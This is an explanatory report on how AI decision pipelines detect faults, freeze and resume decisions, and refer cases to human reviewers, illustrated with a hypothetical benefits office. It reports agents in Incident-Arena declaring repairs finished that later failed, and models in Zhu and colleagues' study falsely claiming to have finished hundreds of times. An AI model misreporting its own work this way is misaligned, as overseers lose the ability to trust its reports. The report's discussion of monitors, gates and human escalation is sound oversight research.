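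The recovery rate for wrong values can overstate recovery. A trial counts as recovered if the environment ends in the correct state, even if the agent read a wrong figure and repeated it to the user. In a benefits office, the figure in the letter is the decision, so this measure would miss the harm.

Noticing a fault was only modestly linked to recovering from it. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times higher when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also accounted for differences between the models, the ratio fell to 1.3 and could have been due to chance. Across all fault types, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they did not. This comparison is misleading because agents often missed wrong values, which were among the easier faults to recover from by Kraishan's measure.

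### Detection without recovery

Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, measured detection and recovery at separate stages. The experiment used 60 anonymised cases based on the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. The experiment was therefore closer to consequential decisions than most, but it involved no decisions about real consumers.

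Each case came with four versions of its evidence. One was clean, one lost details through compression, one lacked required items, and one contained conflicting or distracting material. For every version, Rahman called the language model GLM-5.2 three times. In the decision call, the model made an assessment or recommendation. In the audit call, it looked for problems with the evidence and the decision, and in the escalation call, it tried to recover from them. Seven of the 720 planned calls (60 cases × 4 versions × 3 calls) left no usable record because of connection errors or timeouts.

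An output was well formed if software could read it and find every required field. A stage succeeded if its output was well formed and contained a positive judgment of validity from the model itself.

| Evidence | Well-formed decisions | Well-formed audits | Well-formed escalations | Successes across all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 of 59 | 30 of 58 | 25 of 60 | 85 of 177 |
| Compressed | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 180 |
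| Items missing | 35 of 60 | 41 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 0 of 180 |
| Conflicting | 46 of 58 | 52 of 59 | 37 of 59 | 0 of 176 |

Formatting tended to improve when the evidence got worse. Rahman compared each degraded case with its clean version and found that the share of well-formed outputs rose by 7 to 37 percentage points, depending on the stage and the type of damage. The three increases for missing items could be due to chance. Success fell by 41 to 52 points in all nine comparisons, but a monitor that checked only the format would have recorded an improvement. The experiment doesn't show that bad evidence generally improves formatting, because about half of the clean outputs were malformed, which left a lot of room for a rise.

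The audit stage detected the degradation in all 141 of its well-formed outputs on degraded evidence, although six also carried a false-assurance label. The escalation stage recovered none of the 112 cases for which it produced a well-formed output.

All of these labels come from fields in the model's own outputs, and no independent expert checked them, which affects how the zeros should be interpreted. Every well-formed output counted as a success on clean evidence and a failure on degraded evidence, so the success label may mostly record whether the model considered the evidence adequate. A model that correctly said it could not decide would then count as failing, even though a benefits office would want that answer.

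The escalation stage was also another call to the model, with no person involved. Rahman did not test whether a human reviewer, a different model or a search for the missing evidence would have helped. Rahman ran the experiment once, on one model, and no condition involved stale data. The result is therefore weak evidence about escalation in general, but it shows that a pipeline can detect a problem every time and still have no way to fix it.

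Panthi and Abdelfattah's results suggest that giving the agent a way to fix a problem matters more than describing the problem. When their monitor suspects a fault, it attaches a note to the tool's result, naming the rule that the result broke and listing other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the note. Four models completed 90 of 320 runs on ToolMaze with these notes and 35 of 320 without them. In a follow-up experiment, a note without the list of tools did no better than no note, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Likewise, an alarm about the stale income table would be more useful if it directed the system to the payslips.

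The notes helped with some faults but did not improve completion on those based on Wu's incidents, partly because about two thirds of runs succeeded even without a note. Completion is also a crude measure. A wrong value spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs the researchers could trace, and about two thirds of the affected runs still passed the benchmark's test.

### Removing one gate at a time

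When a system has several monitors, a successful test may not reveal which of them mattered. *IRIS* (Manna, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in an automated materials science workflow that calculates how a crystal's energy changes as its atoms shift. Each of the workflow's seven steps ends at a gate, which is fixed code that either passes the result on or returns an error code. The researchers replayed the workflow on stored calculations and injected 53 faults, of which 30 were errors that could corrupt a result and 23 tightened a limit on correct data.

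The gates caught all 53 faults when every gate was on. With every gate off, 14 of the 30 errors led to wrong results without warning, 12 crashed the workflow and 4 did no harm. The difference between the two conditions measures the gates' combined contribution.

The researchers then switched off only the gate that had caught each error. The workflow still stopped 27 of the 30 errors at a later point, and the other three went uncaught but did no harm in the replay. Checks that also run in normal operation stopped 23 of the 27. The other four were stopped only because of the experimental setup, three by a comparison that exists only in replays and one by a crash caused by removing the gate. Because detection came later, the workflow would have submitted 27,138 calculations before the errors were detected. As a control, the researchers also removed gates that had not caught the fault in question,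 which changed nothing in any of 54 trials.

The benefits office could do the same with a copy of its system and a set of past claims. It would inject the stale table, switch off the freshness check and follow the claims to the end. If the comparison with payslips still held the affected claims, the freshness check would mainly save time. If the copy produced wrong letters, the freshness check would be the only protection against that fault. The office would probably get worse results than those from IRIS, where the faults reproduced problems the researchers had already met and the stored calculations supplied a correct answer for comparison.

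A monitor can also be broken without anyone knowing. Wu found that 67 automated checks had been running empty commands for months and checking nothing. Wu's remedy was to break the system on purpose and confirm that each check raised an alarm. To test the freshness check, the office could backdate every row in a test copy of the income table and see whether the alarm goes off.

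## Freezing a decision, and resuming it

If the benefits office responds to an alarm by freezing claims, it must choose which ones to hold and for how long. Once the fault is gone, it has to restart each claim without losing it, paying it twice or repeating the original mistake. The evidence on these choices comes from benchmark tasks, simulations and constructed cases, apart from incident records and one account of a live commercial system. None of the experiments involved a person waiting for a decision.

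### The steps of a freeze

A freeze starts with a trigger, such as a monitor's alarm, repeated errors from one component, or a reviewer who notices something odd. The office then sets the scope. It can hold a single claim whose payslip contradicts the income table, a class of claims (such as those from people who changed employer since the last good copy), or all 950 automated claims. A narrow freeze delays fewer people, but it only works if the office knows which claims the fault affects.

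Next, the system saves each held claim, including the documents, the figures and rules it used, the stage it reached, and any request it already sent to the payment service. This record has to survive a restart, because engineers often restart a system to repair it. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial platform for managing chain businesses that does this. When an agent proposes a risky action, the software marks the task "pending approval" and writes that state to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the task's progress. After a restart, it rebuilds the task from the checkpoint alone, so the hold lasts until a person confirms the action.

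This is the developers' own account, so it is better evidence that the design is practical than that it never loses a task. The trigger is also based on the risk of the action itself, so a routine payment would probably go through even if the earnings figures behind it were stale.

The office should then tell each affected claimant that the claim is pending and not refused, roughly how long the wait will be, and whom to contact if the rent is due. A test can check that the number of notices sent matches the number of claims held, so an office holding 950 claims should send 950 notices.

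The office should write down the conditions for release before it needs them. For the stale table, the conditions might be that the copying job has written new rows, the freshness check passes, and a sample of held claims gives the right amounts when recalculated. It is not enough for someone to declare the fault fixed. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), language-model agents tried to repair systems with planted faults and declared when they had finished. They failed in 1,948 of 3,000 trials, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, passed 59% of its trials. Some repairs worked when the agent declared it had finished but failed later, and others left the damage in place.

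It is therefore safer to release the claims in batches and watch the first batch closely. Batching also keeps the reviewers from being overloaded. After a three-day freeze, the office holds 2,850 claims. If one in ten needs a reviewer when the system rechecks it, the reviewers will have 285 claims to handle. They have spare capacity for 30 a day, so this would take them nearly ten working days.

### Circuit breakers

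A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a component after repeated errors. It keeps one slow or broken component from holding up everything that depends on it. Ten of the 150 incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability* involved timeouts that spread. In eight of those, a single slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60 to 80% within minutes.

On the study's single test system, the breaker opened after five failures within 30 seconds and stayed open for 30 seconds. While it was open, components that relied on the broken one immediately received a prepared fallback response instead of waiting for a timeout. Injected faults reached an average of 3.8 components without the breaker and 0.4 with it, an 89% reduction. The breaker added less than 2 milliseconds per request in normal operation.

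A threshold of five failures in 30 seconds would not suit the benefits office, which receives 950 automated claims over an eight-hour day, or about one every 30 seconds. If each claim needs one earnings lookup and the software doesn't retry, the office would not reach that threshold even if every lookup failed. A breaker that counted five failures in a row would open after about two and a half minutes.

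Neither version would react to the stale table, because those lookups succeed. *Compound AI System Reliability* recommends that breakers in AI systems also monitor output quality, such as the relevance of retrieved documents.

A circuit breaker stops the calls, but processing of the claim continues with the fallback response. If that response is an empty earnings field, the model may treat the claimant as having no earnings and award too much. To freeze the decision, the response has to mark the earnings as unavailable, and the software that runs the process has to hold the claim when it receives that response.

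### When stopping does harm

A frozen payment can leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. A freeze can also outlast a deadline, for example if a payment's authorisation expires before anyone reviews the payment. Freezing a machine can cause physical harm. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. A robot arm that halts while holding a full pan over a stove can still be dangerous. Waymo's driverless taxis blocked traffic when they stopped during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

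In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 37 interrupted business processes, such as a chain of billing steps in which one request had timed out. A policy of stopping immediately produced 2 confirmed safe completions, both in cases that were already complete at the start. Four other policies, which kept working by checking, waiting, retrying or undoing steps, each produced 28. None of the five caused a new violation, such as a duplicate action, because the same software check blocked unsafe steps for all of them. Stopping therefore gave up 26 completions without making these cases any safer. This result depends on the check, which a real system may not have.

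A simple rule for deciding whether to freeze a claim compares the two costs:

freeze when chance of error × cost of a wrong decision > cost of delay

Suppose a wrong decision does 50 units of harm and a delay does 4. The office should then freeze a claim if the chance of deciding it wrongly is above 4 ÷ 50, or 8%.

Whether to freeze decisions can have a different answer for the whole system than for one class of claims. Suppose the stale table makes 38 of the day's 950 automated decisions wrong, which is 4%. If 30 of those errors are among the 60 claims where the payslip contradicts the table, the error rate for that class is 50%.

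| What the office does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Issues all 950 decisions | 38 × 50 = 1,900 |
| Freezes all 950 claims | 950 × 4 = 3,800 |
| Freezes only the 60 contradicted claims | 60 × 4 + 8 × 50 = 640 |

Freezing everything is the most expensive choice here, and freezing the right 60 claims is by far the cheapest.

The rule also shows how often an alarm must be right to justify a freeze. Panthi and Abdelfattah's learned checks would flag 21 claims at the office, and about 38% of those would be wrong, so holding them is worthwhile. Checks on format alone would flag about 175 claims, but only 3% of those would be wrong, so issuing them would cost less than holding them.

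The rule assumes the decision will be right after the wait. If the chance of error only falls from 10% to 5%, the freeze prevents an expected harm of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is less than the harm from the delay. The rule also assumes that the harm from delay is fixed. If each day of waiting adds 4 units of harm, a three-day freeze causes 12 and the threshold rises to 24%. In reality, the harm probably jumps on the day the rent is due. Putting numbers on these harms is a judgment about people's lives, and the office should make it openly and not leave it to whoever configures the software.

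### Stalls and silent failures

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) proposes a language for specifying how people and AI agents develop software together. In its formal model, a task can end correctly, in a silent failure, where a defect goes undetected, or in a stall, where work halts until a person decides. A system gains from stopping because some silent failures become stalls when the software makes checks impossible to skip.

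Suppose a task has N stages, and the agent introduces a defect at each stage with probability p. K validators check each stage, and each misses a defect with probability v. They may all share a blind spot, so a proportion r of checks depends on a single common miss. The chance that every validator misses a defect is

m = r × v + (1 − r) × vᴷ

If the validators catch the defect, the agent tries to repair it and fails with probability f, in which case the task stalls. This gives upper limits for both outcomes:

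silent failures ≤ N × p × m

stalls ≤ N × p × (1 − m) × f

Prifti and colleagues use illustrative values of N = 5, p = 0.1, K = 3, v = 0.2, r = 0.3 and f = 0.1. With these, m is about 0.066, so at most 3.3% of tasks fail silently and at most 4.7% stall. Without enforced checks, at least 41% fail silently and none stall.

The comparison overstates the benefit of enforcement because it assumes that an agent checking its own work catches no errors. The stall figure also omits false alarms that halt correct work. Most of the remaining silent failures come from a weakness the validators share, so adding more validators with the same weakness would barely help. If the validators' errors were independent, m would fall to 0.008.

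A benchmark that grades only completed tasks counts a stall as a failure. Prifti and colleagues conclude that such a benchmark cannot measure the value of a gate that stops to wait for a person, and that the gate lowers the score whenever it stops a task the agent would have got right. With assumed costs of 50 for a wrong decision and 4 for a delay, the benchmark scores the two the same even though a wrong decision costs more than twelve times as much. A recovery test should therefore report stalls and silent failures separately.

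### Choosing where to resume

Suppose the office's software saves a checkpoint after each stage. For one held claim, checkpoint A contains the form and payslips, which have passed their checks. Checkpoint B, saved later, contains an entitlement calculated from the stale table. If the software restores the latest checkpoint, it will continue from B and issue the wrong amount.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, distinguish the states a system has saved from the states it may reuse. They set out a contract under which the system, after a failure, either grants permission to continue, naming a starting point and an action, or withholds permission. To continue, it can retry the failed step, roll back to an earlier state, resume from a saved one, or replan the remaining steps. If it withholds permission, it halts or escalates to a person.

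A grant is valid only if current evidence supports the starting point and the rules allow the action from that point. For example, even if checkpoint A is sound, the rules may forbid a retry when a payment request might already have gone out. Checkpoint A can also stop being valid if the benefit rules change during the freeze, because a check that passed last week may no longer count.

The contract has four requirements:

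1. The system keeps saved states separate from states that are eligible for reuse.
2. It decides whether to continue, from where and by what action, and records the reason.
3. It carries out that decision and no other, so that withholding really does stop the automated path.
4. It keeps the evidence needed to check the decision, and limits the number of attempts.

The fourth requirement can fail if the count of attempts is part of the state that a rollback restores, because each rollback then resets the count and the system can loop forever. Zhang and Liu keep the count in a separate record that a rollback cannot change.

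A correct final result does not prove that the recovery was sound. The system might resume from B, a state it should have rejected, and produce the right letter only because a later step happened to correct the amount. Next time, the later step might not help. A system that correctly halts has still not completed its task, so testers need some cases where the system must continue and others where it must halt. If every case required halting, a system that always halts would get a perfect score.

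Zhang and Liu ran four scripted challenges and 20 paired ones in which software restored real files. They showed that a system can restore a saved state exactly, or reach a successful final result, and still have started from a forbidden point. The researchers supplied the rules for which starting points were eligible, so the experiments don't show that a system could work this out for itself. At the benefits office, someone would have to write a rule that no calculation from the stale table is an eligible starting point.

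### Retrying, replanning and going back to the source

Retrying cannot fix a permanent fault such as the stale table, and unlimited retries cost money. In one incident in *Compound AI System Reliability*, a loop kept retrying after a malformed response and cost $2,400 over a weekend.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested software that matches its response to the type of fault. It retries after a timeout, repairs malformed arguments, fetches information again when it is outdated, and checks contradictory evidence against an independent source. It then verifies the result. Every attempt, including a failed one, uses part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out the software escalates or stops.

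The experiment used 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools and seven types of fault. The matched responses completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for retrying alone and 93.8% for starting again with a new plan. Some of these runs contained no fault, which raises all three figures. In a separate experiment that allowed only one recovery attempt, the gaps were wider, with completion rates of 94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2% respectively. This makes sense, since a system with several attempts can still recover after a few useless ones.

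The software's table of responses covers the same kinds of fault the researchers injected, so these results probably overstate how well it would handle unanticipated faults. The software also has to identify the fault correctly. If the office's software mistook the stale table for a timeout, it would repeat the lookup, get a plausible figure and carry on.

Recovery also depends on what the later stages can see. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split the work on 120 difficult arithmetic problems among four stages, each of which saw only the previous stage's output. They made the first stage pass on a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer, then varied how many later stages could also see the original problem.

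On Qwen3-14B, accuracy under the fault was about 21% when no later stage received the original problem, 53% when the next stage received it, and 60% when all three did. Replacing every word of the problem with a blank removed the benefit, so the gain came from the wording rather than the longer prompt. Adding an agent to inspect the work changed no item's result on either of the two Qwen models when the agent lacked the problem, but raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on Qwen3-14B when the agent had it. Passing along the full message history was a poor substitute because the history contained the fault.

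A held claim should therefore restart from the form and the payslips, without any summary or calculation made before the freeze. Unlike an arithmetic problem, however, a claim may not contain everything needed to resolve it. If the claimant attached no payslip, the system cannot reconstruct the right earnings, and the claim has to wait for a new copy of the table. Going back to the source may also mean starting again. Without any fault, the four-stage pipeline scored 57% on Qwen3-14B, while a single call to the same model scored 83%, so much of the recovery may have come from later stages solving the problem themselves.

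### Duplicate actions and unknown outcomes

Restarting is most dangerous when the system has already acted on the outside world, because it may repeat the action. An operation is idempotent if repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. Setting a claimant's monthly payment to 500 is idempotent, but sending 500 is not. Software can make sending money safe to repeat by attaching a unique key to each payment, so that the payment service ignores repeated requests.

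In 200 of Xu's trials with interrupted or replayed actions, each of three simpler versions of the software repeated the action 117 times, while the full version never did. The full version records each action in a ledger before taking it, sends a key, and checks the database for the outcome after a crash. When Xu removed the ledger and some related functions, the software still caused no duplicates in 300 trials. However, in all 170 trials that tested for missing records, the database contained an action that the software had no record of completing. Successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300.

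Idempotency is not enough, because the office also needs to know whether the first payment went out so that it can send the right letter, answer the claimant's call and close the case.

After a freeze, the corrected amount often differs from the original. If the office derives the key from the claimant and the amount, a payment of 530 gets a different key from the earlier payment of 500, and a service that compares only keys will pay both. Deriving the key from the claimant and the month would be safer. The office could also make the request conditional, for example by asking the service to pay for March only if March is unpaid. In a later set of Xu's trials, where the database's reply was lost or delayed, the simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update. They never repeated a change to a case's status, because the database first checked the current status and rejected the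 second request.

These protections slow the system. The full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one, although a benefits office with 1,000 claims a day would hardly notice. A bigger concern is that the full version doesn't mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so the recovery mechanism can itself hold up work. When Xu injected faults into the step that saves this evidence, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

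After a timeout, the system may not be able to tell at once whether a payment failed, went through, or is still on its way. Zhu and colleagues point out that a query showing no payment doesn't rule one out, since the first request may arrive later. Retrying is safe if the service still recognises the key, but keys expire. The office could also send a second instruction to reverse the payment, but that instruction can time out too, and some actions, such as sending a letter, can't be reversed.

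Zhu and colleagues gave two small open-weight models cases of this kind, with a software check that blocked unsafe actions. Each model tried 29 cases with only the evidence, and again with a planning program's recommended next step as well. The models reached a confirmed safe completion in 9 of 58 attempts without the recommendation and 30 of 58 with it. They also falsely claimed to have finished 218 times without the recommendation and 76 times with it.

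In the 37-case simulation, fixed rules for checking and waiting did as well as the planner and needed far less computation, so the results do not show that elaborate planning is necessary. The planner also had the advantage of a complete list of what might have happened and when each effect could arrive, which no benefits office would have. An office usually has to ask its payment provider how long a request can remain in transit, and hand the case to a person if the provider cannot say.

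### What to check after release

A recovery test should continue after the office lifts the freeze, because some mistakes appear only then. For the stale table, testers should check four things:

1. The office has not lost any claim. After a three-day freeze, the claims decided, withdrawn or still waiting in a known queue must add up to 2,850. The tester should restart the servers during the freeze, since an unsaved claim would disappear at that point.
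2. No claimant has received two decisions or two payments for the same month. The tester should check this in the payment service's own records, because the office's log may be missing the very action that caused the duplicate.
3. No decision rests on stale evidence. The new table may be correct while something else has changed, for example if a claimant found a job during the wait.
4. The office has found and reopened every decision it issued during the fault.

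Prifti and colleagues offer a useful design for the third check. When work pauses, their system keeps the decisions people have made, so nobody has to make them again, but discards its validators' approvals. When work resumes, every validator runs again on the current state. A test can confirm this by changing one claimant's circumstances during the freeze and checking whether the released decision reflects the change.

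The fourth check covers people whose claims the system got wrong before the freeze. To find all of these decisions, the office needs a record of which copy of the table each one used. Dates alone could miss a decision that the system calculated during the fault but issued after the repair. The tester can choose 20 claims that have known correct amounts and that the stale table gets wrong, put them through the system before the alarm, and count how many the office later reopens and corrects.

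## Rerouting cases to human reviewers

Rerouting a claim to a human reviewer lets the office decide it before the fault is fixed. The reviewer can help only if the system refers the claims it gets wrong, and a fault can disrupt the rule that selects them. The evidence on referral rules comes mainly from benchmarks and simulated experts. The evidence on reviewers is better because real professionals received wrong AI advice in several experiments, although mostly on written cases with nobody waiting for the result.

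### Which claims to refer

A referral rule can use the model's confidence, a monitor's alarm or the type of case. The benefits office might refer any claim for which the model's confidence is below 90%, any claim whose payslip contradicts the income table, and every claim that would end someone's payments.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set the confidence threshold by comparing costs as in the rule for freezing, but use the cost of a review instead of the cost of delay. If a review costs 4 units and a wrong decision costs 50, the same figures as before, the office should refer any claim that the model has less than a 92% chance of getting right. This assumes that the model's confidence is accurate and that the reviewer is always right.

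Language models don't follow this rule by themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight of them records of human decisions, including loan approvals, and told them how often a simple prediction was right in similar cases. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B referred most cases only when that accuracy was below about 54%, while four other models kept referring most cases until it reached at least 91%. These are older models, and a prediction counted as right if it matched the recorded human decision. Still, replacing one model with another could sharply change how many cases an office refers.

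A confidence rule can work well on ordinary data. *HARISSA* (2026), a system for running language models on local devices, referred 8.7% of the questions in a medical benchmark, which removed 32% of the wrong answers. Referring the same number of questions at random would have removed about a quarter as many wrong answers.

A confidence threshold ignores how good the reviewer is. In learning to defer, developers train a system to choose between its own answer and an expert's. For each past case, the training data contain the right answer and the answer the expert gave. One common method, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick describe in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), adds "refer" to the model's list of possible answers and rewards that option whenever the expert was right. The ideal rule is:

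refer when chance the reviewer is right ≥ chance the model is right

If the model has a 70% chance of reading a handwritten payslip correctly and a reviewer has a 95% chance, the system should refer the claim. On a complicated claim from a self-employed musician, the model might have a 55% chance and the reviewer 50%, so a referral would only add delay. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point, that the best rule does not simply refer the cases where the model is least certain. It also notes that a referral is most useful before the system commits to an action, which for the office means before the letter goes out.

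A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their method tracks each expert's recent record and sends them fewer cases when it worsens. They tested it on simulated experts, whose mistakes the system could learn about quickly, but a benefits office might learn of a reviewer's mistake only from an appeal months later.

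### How a fault upsets the rule

Developers tune these rules on data from a working system. The stale income table would cause no extra referrals, because last month's earnings are no more unusual as model inputs than this month's.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found an extreme example of too few referrals. They tested 16 image models on satellite pictures under simulated worsening conditions such as cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models stayed so confident that a confidence rule would have referred almost no images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports a similar tendency on synthetic data and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the data moved further from the training data, confidence became worse at separating easy cases from hard ones.

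A fault can also cause far too many referrals. In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), researchers set a threshold on clean photographs and then applied it to damaged ones. The system gave no answer for 6% of images after a moderate change in brightness and for 76% after a severe change in contrast. A faulty scanner at the benefits office could therefore make the model read 1,300 as 1,800 with high confidence, or it could lower the model's confidence in every payslip, including those it still reads correctly.

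Learning to defer has a further weakness here, because it also estimates the reviewer's accuracy from normal operation. If reviewers were right 95% of the time when the income table was up to date, the system will still use that figure to decide which claims to send them after the table goes stale.

A referral rule's mistakes are also hard to detect, because nobody checks the model's answers when the system accepts them. The office learns the right answer only for the claims it refers, so a fault that affects only confident answers can stay hidden. To look for such faults, the office could send reviewers ten randomly chosen claims a day from those the system would otherwise settle alone. If the model were wrong on one in ten of the claims settled this way, the first day's sample would have a 65% chance of containing at least one error.

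To test the rule, the office should inject each fault into a copy of the system and measure the share of incorrectly decided claims that the copy refers to reviewers and the share of correctly decided claims that it refers. The total number of referrals can look normal even if the system refers the wrong claims.

### A backlog that outlasts the fault

Suppose a scanner fault raises referrals from 50 to 400 a day and engineers take three days to repair it. The reviewers can handle 80 a day, so the backlog grows by 320 a day and reaches 960. After the repair, referrals return to 50 and the reviewers have room for 30 more, so they need 32 working days to clear it. In general:

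days to clear = days of fault × (referrals during fault − capacity) ÷ (capacity − normal referrals)

Small changes in these numbers matter a great deal:

| Situation | Backlog at the repair | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 960 | 32 |
| The fault lasts six days | 1,920 | 64 |
| Reviewers manage only 70 claims a day | 990 | about 50 |
| The fault raises referrals to only 200 a day | 360 | 12 |

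A load test therefore has to measure how many referrals each fault causes, how long the fault lasts, and how many reviews the staff complete per day during a surge. The office can count the referrals without involving reviewers by injecting the fault into a copy of the system. To measure the reviewers' pace, it needs them to work through realistic claims for several days, because a team that completes 100 claims on one busy day may not sustain that pace for a week.

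The test should also record how long the oldest claim waits. If the office takes claims in order, the last one to join the queue before the repair waits 12 working days. During the 32 days it takes to clear the backlog, 1,600 ordinary referrals join the queue and also wait, although the fault never affected them.

Monthly figures can hide a backlog. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset for testing referral methods, therefore sets the reviewers' capacity for each batch of cases, such as a day's work. Suppose an office's staff can review 80 cases a day, or 1,600 in 20 working days. If 400 people's cases were referred on one day, 320 people would still be waiting that evening, even if the month's total was only 1,350.

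Claims wait a combined 16,800 days from the start of the three-day fault until the backlog clears, counting the claims in the queue at the end of each day. If each day of waiting does 4 units of harm, the total is 67,200 units. The fault caused 1,050 extra referrals. Even if the system would have decided all of those claims wrongly, at 50 units of harm each, issuing the decisions without review would have done 52,500 units of harm. Under these assumptions, referring every doubtful claim does more harm than referring none of the extra ones. The office would do better to refer the 30 claims a day with the most at stake and use another response for the rest.

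Standard learning to defer ignores limits on how many cases each analyst can handle. As *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out, if one fraud analyst is better than everyone else, the method sends that analyst every case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) instead assign cases within each analyst's limit. They tested this on teams of nine synthetic analysts.

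In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) make the threshold depend on the queue. Their rule refers a case only if the expected harm from a wrong answer exceeds the harm from adding one more case to the backlog, including the delay to later cases. They tested it on simulated queues and question-answering benchmarks, with experts who were always right. The rule saves waiting time, but two people with identical claims could be treated differently because one applied on a busier day. An office that adopts such a rule should define a class of claims that always goes to a reviewer.

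Many reviews also fail to fix anything. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of errors that an AI flags in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. Its main assumptions are that the AI flags 80% of the errors detectable by AI, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of those real errors. For every 100 detectable errors, reviewers would check 100 flags and correct 64 errors. Of the other 36 reviews, 20 would be of false flags and 16 would leave a real error uncorrected.

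### The San Francisco power cut

A real queue of this kind formed during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, but it involved driverless taxis, so it serves here only as an example of a queue. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing after traffic lights went dark.

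Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that a surge of requests played a part. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that a choice is safe. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog formed, and in some cases late responses added to the congestion. Waymo gives no figures for the requests, the staff or the delays, so outsiders can't work out how far demand exceeded capacity.

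On a normal day, cars run into confusing situations at different times, and a small team can handle them all. The power cut created thousands of similar situations at once. A scanner fault would likewise create many referrals at once for the benefits office, so the office cannot plan its staffing from the average number of referrals.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. After the outage, it began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means relying more often on the cars' own decisions. A recovery test would need to check both effects.

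### Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

Even with enough time, a reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. The most direct way to measure this bias is to plant errors in the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted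 difference was 14 percentage points.

The 14-point difference arose even though using the advice was optional and only about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from physicians not receiving correct advice, rather than from wrong advice misleading them.

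A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. All 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

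Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a model's naturally occurring errors. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them the model's answer and its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

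When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. The result is still worrying for the benefits office, because a recommendation based on the stale table would cite a real row with the claimant's name on it.

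Reviewers may also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors (29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest) and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). A test should therefore check the final decision as well as whether the reviewer raised a concern.

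The 2023 experiments that made this problem well known found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In a 2023 vignette study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations also made clinicians less accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that showing the clinicians a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

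Results from practice are less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assessment. The two sets of notes were hardly distinguishable, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot. However, this analysis did not plant errors, so it cannot show how many the physicians would have caught.

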